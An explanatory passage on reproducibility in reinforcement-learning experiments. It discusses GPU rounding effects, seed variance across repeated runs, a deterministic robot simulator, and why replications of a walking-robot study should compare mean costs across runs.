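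*GPUSimBench* (2026) describes how tiny rounding differences accumulate in simulations with many contacts. For the walking robot, a difference in the last digit could eventually make a foot land one step later, and the rest of the training would use different data. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that GPU effects were minimal early in training and grew later.

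*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025) reports that repeating a seed did not reliably reproduce its results. Its simulator runs on JAX, the software CRAX also uses. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, five pairs of runs had identical configurations, yet returns within a pair differed by up to 47%. In four of the pairs, one run's cost was at some point more than twice the other's. The paper does not identify the cause, so rounding may explain only part of these differences.

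Suitable software can repeat a training run exactly. *GzDRL* (2026) makes a robot simulator deterministic. In its tests, five training runs from one seed gave identical learning curves, while runs from five different seeds gave widely varying ones. Exact repetition helps find programming errors, but the five identical runs count as only one observation of the algorithm.

Anyone repeating the walking study on another machine should compare averages instead of individual runs. With 21 runs in each study and a standard deviation of 6, the two mean costs could easily differ by 3.7 through chance alone.
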